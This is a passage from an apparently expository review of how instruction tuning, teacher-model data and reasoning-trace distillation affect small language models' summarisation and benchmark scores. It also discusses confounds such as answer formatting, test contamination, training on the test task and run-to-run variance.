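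The broad data had lowered scores on Natural Questions, but here it helped both models. On ROUGE-1, the 7B model scored higher after either kind of tuning than the untuned 13B model, so tuning on ChatGPT's answers helped more than nearly doubling the number of parameters. On ROUGE-L, however, the untuned 13B model scored slightly higher than both tuned 7B models, and on ROUGE-2 it scored higher than the one tuned on the broad data.

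It is also unclear whether readers would notice the gains. Zhang and colleagues found that when one language model led another by more than 5 points on ROUGE-L, people usually rated its summaries higher too. The largest gain from tuning in this table is 3.5 points.

Practice at summarising probably doesn't explain the effect of the broad data. Only 4% of the 50 requests that Gudibande and colleagues read from it were for summaries. General habits, such as keeping to the task and stopping on time, may have carried over. The targeted data consisted of informal posts, so its benefit must also have carried over to a different kind of text. As in the rest of the study, there was no human-written training data for comparison.

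### Replacing the reference summaries

*On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made a more direct comparison by training BART, an older language model with about 350 million parameters, on different summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. One version learned from the dataset's own bullet points, and others from about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5.

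The ROUGE-1 scores here measure word overlap with GPT-3.5's summaries of new articles. BART scored 50.5 after training on the bullet points and 62.0 after training on GPT-3.5's summaries. Alpaca-7B, with 20 times as many parameters, scored 53.4. This shows that a small model can copy its teacher closely on one task, but not that its summaries are good, because the scores only measure similarity to the teacher's summaries.

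Human experts judged summaries by the best version of BART to be as good as or better than GPT-3.5's in 50% of cases, compared with 4% for BART trained on the human-written bullet points. The best version had learned from about 280,000 summaries by a small chat model, Llama 2 7B. The teacher's data clearly helped, but the human summaries were poor, so the comparison doesn't show that a model is a better teacher than a careful writer. Some of the gain may also come from the training method rather than the data, because the best version had extra training. In this training, an automatic measure ranked several candidate summaries of each article by how closely their content matched the teacher's, and BART learned to give the closer ones a higher probability.

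Training on ranked candidate summaries could matter more than model size. Another version of BART was trained on candidates ranked by GPT-4. GPT-4 rated it above a 3-billion-parameter model that had only had ordinary tuning on GPT-4's summaries, though GPT-4 may have favoured a model trained on its own rankings. GPT-4 also rated the best version of BART above GPT-3.5, but the human experts found small weaknesses in that version that the model judges did not detect.

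### Newer models that gain little from tuning

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 general-purpose models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 news articles. Two chat models with about 70 billion parameters wrote new reference summaries to replace the old ones. The small models' summaries were scored against these with BertScore, which compares words by how another language model represents them, so a paraphrase can score well. A separate detector estimated how many summaries were consistent with their articles.

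Five of the base models also had an instruction-tuned version in the test.

| Model | BertScore, untuned | BertScore, tuned | Consistent, untuned | Consistent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 68.9 | 68.4 | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 71.4 | 71.4 | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 67.8 | 67.9 | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.2 | 72.2 | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

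For Llama 3.2, tuning raised the score by 10 to 12 points, while using the larger model raised it by only 2 to 4. For Qwen2, tuning made almost no difference, and tripling the size added 2.5 to 3 points. So neither tuning nor size is more important in general.

The difference from the GPT-3 results may come partly from how Xu and colleagues collected the summaries. Their prompt ended with "Summary:", and they cut off each output at the first line break and removed incomplete sentences. This would have deleted the stray question after the handbag summary. If a base model's main fault is that it doesn't stop, this clean-up does part of what tuning would do. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 had the same clean-up and still gained a lot from tuning. Xu and colleagues found that the untuned Llama models put in too many details and that tuning made their summaries more general.

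The choice of reference summaries is a less likely reason. An older Qwen model wrote one of the two sets, which might have favoured Qwen2, but a Llama model wrote the other and the results were much the same. BertScore also matched human ratings in a small check, where six annotators rated summaries of 20 articles for relevance. They gave the untuned Llama 3.2 3B an average of 2.08 out of 5, its tuned version 4.23, and the untuned Qwen2 0.5B 3.17. The smallest untuned Qwen2 model therefore summarised better than an untuned Llama model six times its size, possibly because Qwen's pretraining text already contained assistant-style answers. The check didn't include a tuned Qwen2 model, so the finding that tuning hardly changed Qwen2 relies on BertScore alone.

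The wording of the prompt could matter more than tuning. On recent BBC articles, adding a sentence that described the model as a helpful summary assistant lowered the tuned Qwen2 0.5B's BertScore from 68.6 to 60.3 and lengthened its summaries from 65 words to 150. The larger Llama 3.2 model's score hardly changed.

All five models scored lower on consistency with the article after tuning, by up to 5.5 percentage points. Tuning may have led them to add unsupported details. But if the tuned models paraphrased more, the detector may also have rejected some accurate summaries, because copied text is the most likely to pass. An older summarisation model that often copied whole sentences scored 99.9%.

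Making a well-tuned model much larger improved these scores very little. On the BBC articles, the tuned Llama 3.2 3B had a BertScore of 75.0, and a tuned Llama 3 70B had 76.1. *Not too long do read* (2025) similarly reports that larger models were not always better at writing very short summaries of scientific papers. A 70B Llama model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning data beat the newer and larger Llama 4, but the two models differ in pretraining as well as tuning.

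### Summarising conversations

Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models*, tested models on two sets of everyday conversations, SAMSum and DialogSum. On SAMSum, the untuned Llama 7B scored 14 on ROUGE-1 and Alpaca scored 18. Tuning raised Falcon 7B's score from 14 to 21. On DialogSum, Alpaca led Llama by only one point, while Falcon gained six from tuning. The Alpaca comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tuning, because the untuned model seems to be Llama 2, whereas Alpaca's developers tuned the original LLaMA.

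GPT-3.5 also scored 14 on both sets, no better than an untuned model. Its summaries were longer than the conversations, by 89% on SAMSum, and ROUGE scores drop sharply when a summary is much longer than its reference. If a reference has 20 words and a summary has 100, the summary can score at most 33, even if it contains every word of the reference. Alpaca scored higher than GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, which shows only that the score was measuring length.

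These figures are averages over six summarisation prompts. With the best prompt for each model, GPT-3.5's score on SAMSum rose to 21 and Llama-2-7B-chat's rose from 18 to 32. Llama's gain was larger than the gain either Alpaca or Falcon got from tuning. Human raters also preferred the tuned models' summaries to those of the untuned models. With the best prompts, they preferred Alpaca's summaries to the references overall, although they found the references more accurate and concise.

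### Teachers against human experts

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) compares summaries by teacher models with summaries by legal experts as training data for Qwen3 models of four sizes. Both sets of summaries cover the same 1,000 Canadian court opinions. The Qwen3 models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests extra training on one task.

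The test set contained 1,049 other opinions in which experts had marked the legal issues, the reasons and the conclusions. A model judge checked what share of these points each summary covered.

| Student | Before this training | Experts' summaries | GPT-5-mini's summaries | Qwen3-14B's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.8 | 59.9 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| 1.7B | 52.2 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 71.7 |
| 4B | 63.1 | 57.1 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
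| 8B | 65.8 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.1 |

After training on Qwen3-14B's summaries, the 1.7B student scored 71.7, higher than the 8B model before training. This closed 90% of its original gap to the teacher, which scored 73.8. The two larger students scored higher than the teacher.

Most of the gain came from the first ten or so training summaries. Ten court cases can't teach a model much law, so the students probably learned what to include in this kind of summary. The errors fit this explanation. After training, the 0.6B student left out far fewer points (31%, down from 56%) but got slightly more points wrong (12%, up from 10%). Only the larger students made fewer factual errors as well as fewer omissions. Adding the teacher's reasoning traces to the training data improved the scores by about one point at most.

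The experts' summaries made the two larger students worse, though probably not because the experts wrote badly. Before training, the experts' text was much less predictable to all the students than the teachers' text, and 1,000 examples may have been too few to learn from it. Some of the tuned students wrote a single sentence or left out the court's decision. The researchers also cut the training opinions to 4,096 tokens, so an expert's summary could refer to parts of a case that were missing from the student's input. A Llama 3.2 student also improved with Qwen3-14B's summaries (from 69.1 to 74.6) and got worse with the experts' (48.2), so a shared model family doesn't explain the result.

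Training on a teacher's summaries does not always help. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) tuned a 0.6B Qwen3 model on about 400 news summaries from each of two 8B teachers. Three model judges then checked the students' summaries of 93 new articles against eight requirements.

| Model | Requirements met | Summaries judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Student before this training | 56.3% | 70% |
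| Same model with two or three examples in the prompt | 70.2% | 83% |
| Trained on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries | 56.9% | 78% |
| Trained on summaries from a DeepSeek-R1 model | 75.1% | 73% |

The DeepSeek teacher, a Llama model trained on reasoning traces, met 88.6% of the requirements, so its students closed 58% of the gap. The other teacher met only 68.8%, and its students hardly improved. Chaganti attributes the difference to the DeepSeek teacher's reasoning training. That is hard to establish from one pair of teachers, since the DeepSeek teacher also wrote more specific summaries and the checklist rewarded specific points.

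A few examples in the prompt gave the student about three quarters of the gain from the better teacher, without any training. The prompted model was also more faithful to the articles than either group of trained students. On the 22 shortest articles, the DeepSeek teacher's students were faithful only 55% of the time, compared with 64% before training. Chaganti found that they padded their summaries with specific but unsupported claims when the article contained little information. The teacher stayed accurate on short articles, so its students had learned to write specific summaries without learning to check that the article supported them.

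## What else can explain a higher benchmark score

In the news summarisation tests, cutting off each output at the first line break had some of the same effect as tuning. Tests with answer keys avoid the biases of human and model judges, but a tuned model can still outscore its base model on them for reasons other than greater capability. It may put its answers where the scoring program looks for them, its training data may have resembled the test or even included the test questions, or it may have been lucky. The base model may also have already had some assistant-style training, which would hide part of tuning's effect.

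### Answers in the wrong format

A scoring program usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place and marks a base model's correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere. Tuning data often uses the expected format, so the tuned model rarely loses marks this way.

*EvE* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, clearly shows how the scoring rule can change the apparent effect of tuning. It tested a base model and several tuned versions on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and scored the answers in two ways. Strict scoring accepted only a number written after four hash signs, the format used in the training data. Flexible scoring also accepted a boxed answer or, failing that, the last number in the output. The base model scored 27.9% under strict scoring and 73.5% under flexible scoring, while a version tuned with Adam, a standard algorithm, scored 59.4% under both. Tuning therefore seemed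 to raise the score by 31.5 points under strict scoring and lower it by 14.1 points under flexible scoring. Even flexible scoring may slightly underrate the base model, since a model that answers correctly and then starts on another problem can end with the wrong number.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) recommends using several graders and publishing the rules for extracting answers, because researchers could otherwise pick the grader that favours their own model.

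*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) proposes a fuller test for models that sort software bug reports into four levels of severity. It would run the same model under four conditions:

1. a plain prompt
2. the same prompt, with the output restricted to the four labels
3. the restricted output, with worked examples in the prompt
4. the tuned model, with the same restriction

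The second score minus the first gives the points lost to format failure, and the fourth minus the third gives what tuning adds beyond a few examples. The researchers had not run this test. They couldn't tell how much of the large gap between their tuned and untuned runs came from format, because the runs also differed in prompt template and decoding settings, and they no longer had the raw answers.

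### Practice at the kind of question on the test

Training data can raise a model's score on a test without containing any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models.

They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To allow for differences in computing, they fitted

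$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in pretraining, $r$ is the score from random guessing and $c_e$ marks the point at which models begin to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computing. They then tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again. They also repeated the procedure with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

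| Advantage of newer models, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Base models, after the same tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuned models, as released | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| Tuned models, after the same tuning | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The advantage almost disappeared because the older models gained far more from the extra tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the released chat models differed so much because the developers of early models, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, aimed for human preference rather than benchmark scores.

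Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was skill at multiple choice. The usual version of the test gives the model four lettered options, and the model picks a letter. A cloze version doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models led by 6.8 points with lettered options and by 0.8 in the cloze version. On ARC, a set of school science questions that normally uses the cloze format, they had no advantage until the researchers added lettered options, which gave them a 12-point lead.

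These MMLU prompts contained five worked examples, so a few examples don't make up for a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions. Part of Vicuna-7B's 12-point gain on MMLU could therefore come from skill at multiple choice, even though Zheng and colleagues also used five examples. A cloze test of Vicuna and its base model would help settle this.

Giving every model the same extra tuning is a good control for practice, but it can also hide real differences in ability. Six hundred thousand maths problems with solutions may teach some mathematics as well as the form of the test. If an earlier dataset had taught the same mathematics, the extra tuning would erase that dataset's advantage, which would then be mistaken for familiarity with the test. The control can also leave some of the effect of practice in place. On MMLU Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, it reduced the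 newer models' advantage only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, perhaps because most of the tuning questions had four options.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) use a control that needs almost no data. They train each model by reinforcement learning, first on a single question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, where they reward whichever answer the model gives most often across 32 attempts. For a group of models tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average lead over the base model fell from 27 points in published scores to almost nothing after this training. The training also raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model's score on 500 problems from MATH from 0.6 to 40.5, and reduced a tuned version's lead over it from 49.4 points to 5.8.

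The published scores came from different papers with different settings, which may have widened the original gaps. Models that trained on half of the test questions did almost equally well on the other half, which suggests that they overfit little. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning traces, kept its lead after the alignment, so its gain probably came from more than familiarity with the test.

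### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a narrower problem, in which the training data contains the test questions or close paraphrases of them. Developers usually check for it by searching for strings of words that appear in both the training data and the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that paraphrases easily get past such a search. They had a language model reword test questions until the search no longer flagged them, then tuned Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions. Its score rose from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU.

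That was deliberate, but it can also happen by accident when a model writes the training data. CodeAlpaca contains 20,000 programming tasks that text-davinci-003 wrote by the Self-Instruct method. Yang and colleagues found paraphrases of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in it. One of these problems is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$, which any author of programming exercises might think of. The human and model mixture in the Camels study included CodeAlpaca, so contamination could explain the mixture's gain on HumanEval. However, GPT4-Alpaca gave a slightly larger gain without CodeAlpaca.

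A teacher model may also pass on questions it has memorised. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model wrote whole questions and answers, many of them nearly identical to records in its tuning data. The researchers found the matches with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They conservatively estimate that matching by wording missed at least nine in ten of these matches, because details such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question had changed.

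They then tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 records produced this way. It scored 78.5 on GSM8K, compared with 73.8 for a copy tuned on the original data. It scored slightly lower than the copy on MMLU (60.5 against 61.2) and much lower on a test of following instructions (50.3 against 66.2). Distillation can therefore amount to training on the teacher's own dataset, including any test questions in it. However, they didn't trace test questions from teacher to student, and their method requires control over the opening marker, which closed models don't normally allow.

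In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for an even looser kind of overlap, in which learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found at least one such training item for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Published filtering methods removed at most 6.5% of the overlapping pairs.

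They measured the effect with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in the data they searched. They tuned three base models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworked versions of 125 MuSR questions. The table shows how far ahead the models tuned with the reworked questions were after ten passes through the data.

| Base model | Lead on the 125 duplicated questions | Lead on 125 other questions |
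|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Most of the gain carried over to questions with no duplicates in the tuning data, so the models had learned something about this type of question and not just particular answers. That makes the result hard to distinguish from the effect of training on the test task. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that similar material isn't enough to raise the score, because tuning Olmo 3 on the most similar texts in its existing data barely changed its MuSR score. But they had found no MuSR-like problems in that data, so tuning on those texts didn't give the model practice at the task.

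Better filters compare meanings as well as words. Yang and colleagues retrieved the training items closest to each test question and had GPT-4 judge whether they were the same. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, which looked for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend testing on a second benchmark from the same field. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark. Yang and colleagues favour previously unpublished questions, which prevent contamination, though a model may still have practised the same kind of task.

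### Base models that have already seen assistant text

Unlike the problems above, assistant-style text in pretraining usually makes tuning look less useful than it is. Suppose a base model would score 40 without such text, scores 48 with it, and scores 50 after tuning. Comparing scores before and after tuning would show a gain of 2 points from instruction data, although the assistant-style text and tuning together added 10. Including such text in pretraining is common. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as models whose developers deliberately put instruction data into pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of pretraining text partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly add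 data meant to improve particular skills before the final stages of training.

Web pages collected since late 2022 can also contain text that people copied from chatbots. A base model may therefore have learned from another company's model even if its developer didn't deliberately collect that model's answers. None of these studies measured how much this adds to benchmark scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families of base models with different amounts of such text. Pythia's pretraining data probably contained little of it, Llama 2's perhaps somewhat more, and Qwen 1.5's included instruction data by design. As released, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, and Qwen 1.5 scored best for its computing budget. After the same task tuning, the scores of all three families followed much the same trend. The apparent benefit of instruction data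 would therefore have been enormous in a study that tuned only Pythia, but might have been very small in one that tuned only Qwen 1.5.

The most direct control is to use a base model with published pretraining data and search that data for assistant text, but the search is slow. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text for their search, and this was only a small sample of the pretraining data. An easier control is to compare two tuned versions of the same base model, since their shared pretraining can't give either version an advantage unless it already covers what one of the datasets would have taught.

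### Random seeds and settings

A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its score changes from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three maths benchmarks. The scores varied most on AIME 2024, a competition exam with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

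If a model has a probability $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly, and its answers to $n$ questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 30 questions, the standard deviation can be at most 9.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is probably closer to the difference between the best and worst runs. Either way, a 5-point gain from a single run on AIME is very weak evidence that a model has improved. Averaging over $K$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$, so ten runs, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, would reduce a standard deviation of 8 points to 2.5.

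Evaluation settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. In a retest of published models under one set of conditions, the gains from adding reinforcement learning to an already distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within the variation between random seeds. The gains from supervised tuning held up better across benchmarks.

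Repeating the test doesn't show how much a score depends on chance in training, where a random seed can determine, for instance, the order of the examples. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, two models tuned on the same data with the same settings developed opposite biases, one towards the label "Major" and the other towards the ends of the scale. The researchers had trained each model only once, so they declined to attribute the difference to the models' architectures. More runs also can't make up for a small set of questions, since 30 questions may happen to suit one model however often it answers them.

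### Two base models and two sources of answers

The smallest experiment that can separate the effect of the data from that of the base model uses two base models and two sets of answers to the same prompts, one written by people and one by a teacher model. Tuning each base model on each set gives four kinds of tuned model.

The experimenters would match the answers for correctness and length, and remove anything close to a test question from the prompts and both sets of answers. They would train each of the four combinations several times with different seeds, and test each tuned model several times. They would use the same tests for all the models, tuned and untuned, including a control benchmark from the same field, and score the answers flexibly. The test prompts for the untuned base models would include worked examples. Ideally, neither base model's pretraining data would include assistant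 text.

*Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) used a similar design to train several models of about 7 billion parameters on several datasets of questions about tables. One dataset gave the best results on the most unfamiliar tasks whichever model the researchers started from. But the starting models were already instruction-tuned, and the datasets differed in other ways besides who wrote the answers.

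Suppose the experiment gives these invented scores.

| | Human answers | Teacher's answers | Gain from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Base model B | 60 | 68 | 8 |

Changing the data raises the score by 8 points on average, which is called the main effect of the data. The main effect of the base model is 20 points. These add up to the 28-point gap between the best and worst combinations, so here it makes sense to say that 29% of the gap is due to the data.

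Now suppose the scores are these instead.

| | Human answers | Teacher's answers | Gain from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Base model B | 60 | 64 | 4 |

The main effect of the data is still 8 points, but it's an average of two different gains. The difference between them is the interaction,

$$(64 - 60) - (52 - 40) = -8.$$

The best combination now beats the worst by 24 points. If we start with base model A and human answers and change the data first, the score rises by 12 points, then by another 12 when we change the base model, so the data accounts for 50% of the gain. If we change the base model first, the score rises by 20 points, then by 4 when we change the data, so the data accounts for 17%. Averaging the two orders gives 33%, but that is only a convention. The same scores give a different share for each order, so no single percentage is the right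 one.

Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each combination gets five runs, the standard error is 0.9 points for the main effect of the data and 1.8 for the interaction. The experiment would easily detect an interaction of 8 points but could miss one of 3. Halving either standard error would take four times as many runs.

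Whether there is an interaction can depend on the units used to measure the gain. In the first table, the teacher's answers add 8 points to both models' scores, but they reduce base model A's errors by 13% (from 60 to 52) and base model B's by 20% (from 40 to 32).

Experiments suggest that the gain from a dataset often depends on the model trained on it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models gained much more than newer ones from the same data. In the Camels study, smaller LLaMA models also gained much more than larger ones from the same data. The three base models in the MuSR experiment, however, gained nearly the same amount on the questions without duplicates. They were also similar in size.

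Ren and colleagues made a two-by-two comparison by training Llama 2 and Mistral on human and GPT-4 solutions. On GSM8K, Mistral with GPT-4's solutions scored highest, 23.3 points above Llama 2 with human solutions, which scored lowest. Switching from human solutions to GPT-4's raised the score by 6.4 points for Llama 2 and 16.3 for Mistral, so the data accounts for 27% of the 23.3-point difference if it is changed before the model and 70% if it is changed after. These figures are rough because both models had already had chat training. Someone who has already chosen Mistral needs only the gain for that model.

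## Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces

The GPT-4 solutions that helped Mistral and Llama 2 in Ren and colleagues' experiment included the reasoning behind each answer. Microsoft had tried this kind of data on a large scale in 2023 with Orca. Its researchers thought that earlier imitation models had learned mostly style because their training answers were short and revealed little of the teacher model's reasoning. They therefore asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to reason step by step and justify their answers, then tuned LLaMA 13B on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4.

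On Big-Bench Hard, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna-13B and about as high as ChatGPT, but lower than GPT-4. The benchmark has an answer key, so a more polished style alone can't explain the result. But Orca was also trained on more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, and its questions came from the Flan collection of academic tasks, which resemble the benchmark far more than ordinary chat does, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on explanations contributed.

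Better teacher models for this appeared in late 2024. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, precede the final answer with a long reasoning trace in which they try an approach, check it and often go back. OpenAI hid o1's traces. Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed theirs to users, which made it possible to train small models on them (*OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025).

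### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 804,745 examples, without reinforcement learning.

About 600,000 of these examples are reasoning traces, written by a version of R1 from partway through its training. The researchers sampled several traces for each question and kept only those with correct answers. They also dropped traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 12 times as much text as Vicuna's ShareGPT data.

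The table shows the students' scores on AIME 2024, on 500 problems from MATH, on GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) and on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
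| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests but did much worse on science and programming. Its GPQA score is only 9 points above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. A small model can apparently learn from the traces how to work through maths problems, but GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and a 1.5B model can store less of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls it suspicious that the benefit of distillation differs so much between MATH and GPQA, and warns that distilled models may do well on a particular set of benchmarks and less well in general.

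The base model also mattered, and not only because of its size. The Llama 70B student did no better on AIME than the Qwen 14B student, which has a fifth of the parameters.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

R1 learned to reason without a stronger model's traces, so a smaller model might be able to do the same. DeepSeek tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32B student, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

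| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Both models started from the same base, and programs checked their answers, so the 26-point difference on AIME can't be due to the base model or a judge's preferences. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's text helped more than long reinforcement learning. However, the traces carry over the results of reinforcement learning on a far larger model, R1. Distillation took little compute because DeepSeek had already trained R1. DeepSeek reports that this training took 147,000 processor-hours, of which making the tuning data took only 5,000.

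A teacher isn't strictly necessary, though. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model before o1, so its training data could not have included reasoning models' traces. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

### A thousand traces or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to get strong reasoning from as little data as possible. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from maths competitions and exams, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes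 on 16 processors.

*LIMO* (2025) used just 817 examples on a model of the same size and type. Its title and argument follow LIMA's. Its "less-is-more reasoning" hypothesis is that the base model already has the mathematical knowledge, and that a few detailed solutions are enough to make the model use it.

Several groups tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on reasoning traces. The results can be compared only roughly, because the scores come from different groups and DeepSeek started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned version.

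| Training traces | Number | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | – |
| s1, from Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1, from QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke, from R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek, from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

With the first row as the starting point, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH and 58% on GPQA. The 1,000 traces in s1 produced half of that gain on AIME and more than four fifths of it on MATH. A thousand traces can't teach a model much mathematics, so LIMO's explanation is probably right for much of the improvement. It fits the other half of the AIME gain less well, although the two datasets differ in teacher as well as size.

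On AIME's 30 questions, the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means 15 correct answers instead of 8. The MATH result is more reliable, with 43 more correct answers out of 500. Some of the gain may also come from practice on AIME-style questions, because the researchers' collection included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. They removed test questions by searching for shared strings of eight words, which misses paraphrases.

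Only 53.6% of the traces in s1 ended in a correct answer, according to a check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process. Their choice of questions seems to have mattered more. Choosing 1,000 questions at random, by trace length alone or by diversity alone lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the 1,000 they selected.

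They also improved the tuned model's results without more data. When the model is about to end its reasoning, a program blocks the end token and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues and sometimes finds a mistake. In one example, it counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after "Wait" and found the third. The method raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7, a gain of two questions.

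### Testing each ingredient

The comparison of 32B models mixes differences in questions, teachers and amounts of data. Guha and colleagues separated these in more than 1,000 experiments by changing one step in making the data at a time. For each experiment, they generated 31,600 examples, tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of maths, code and science.

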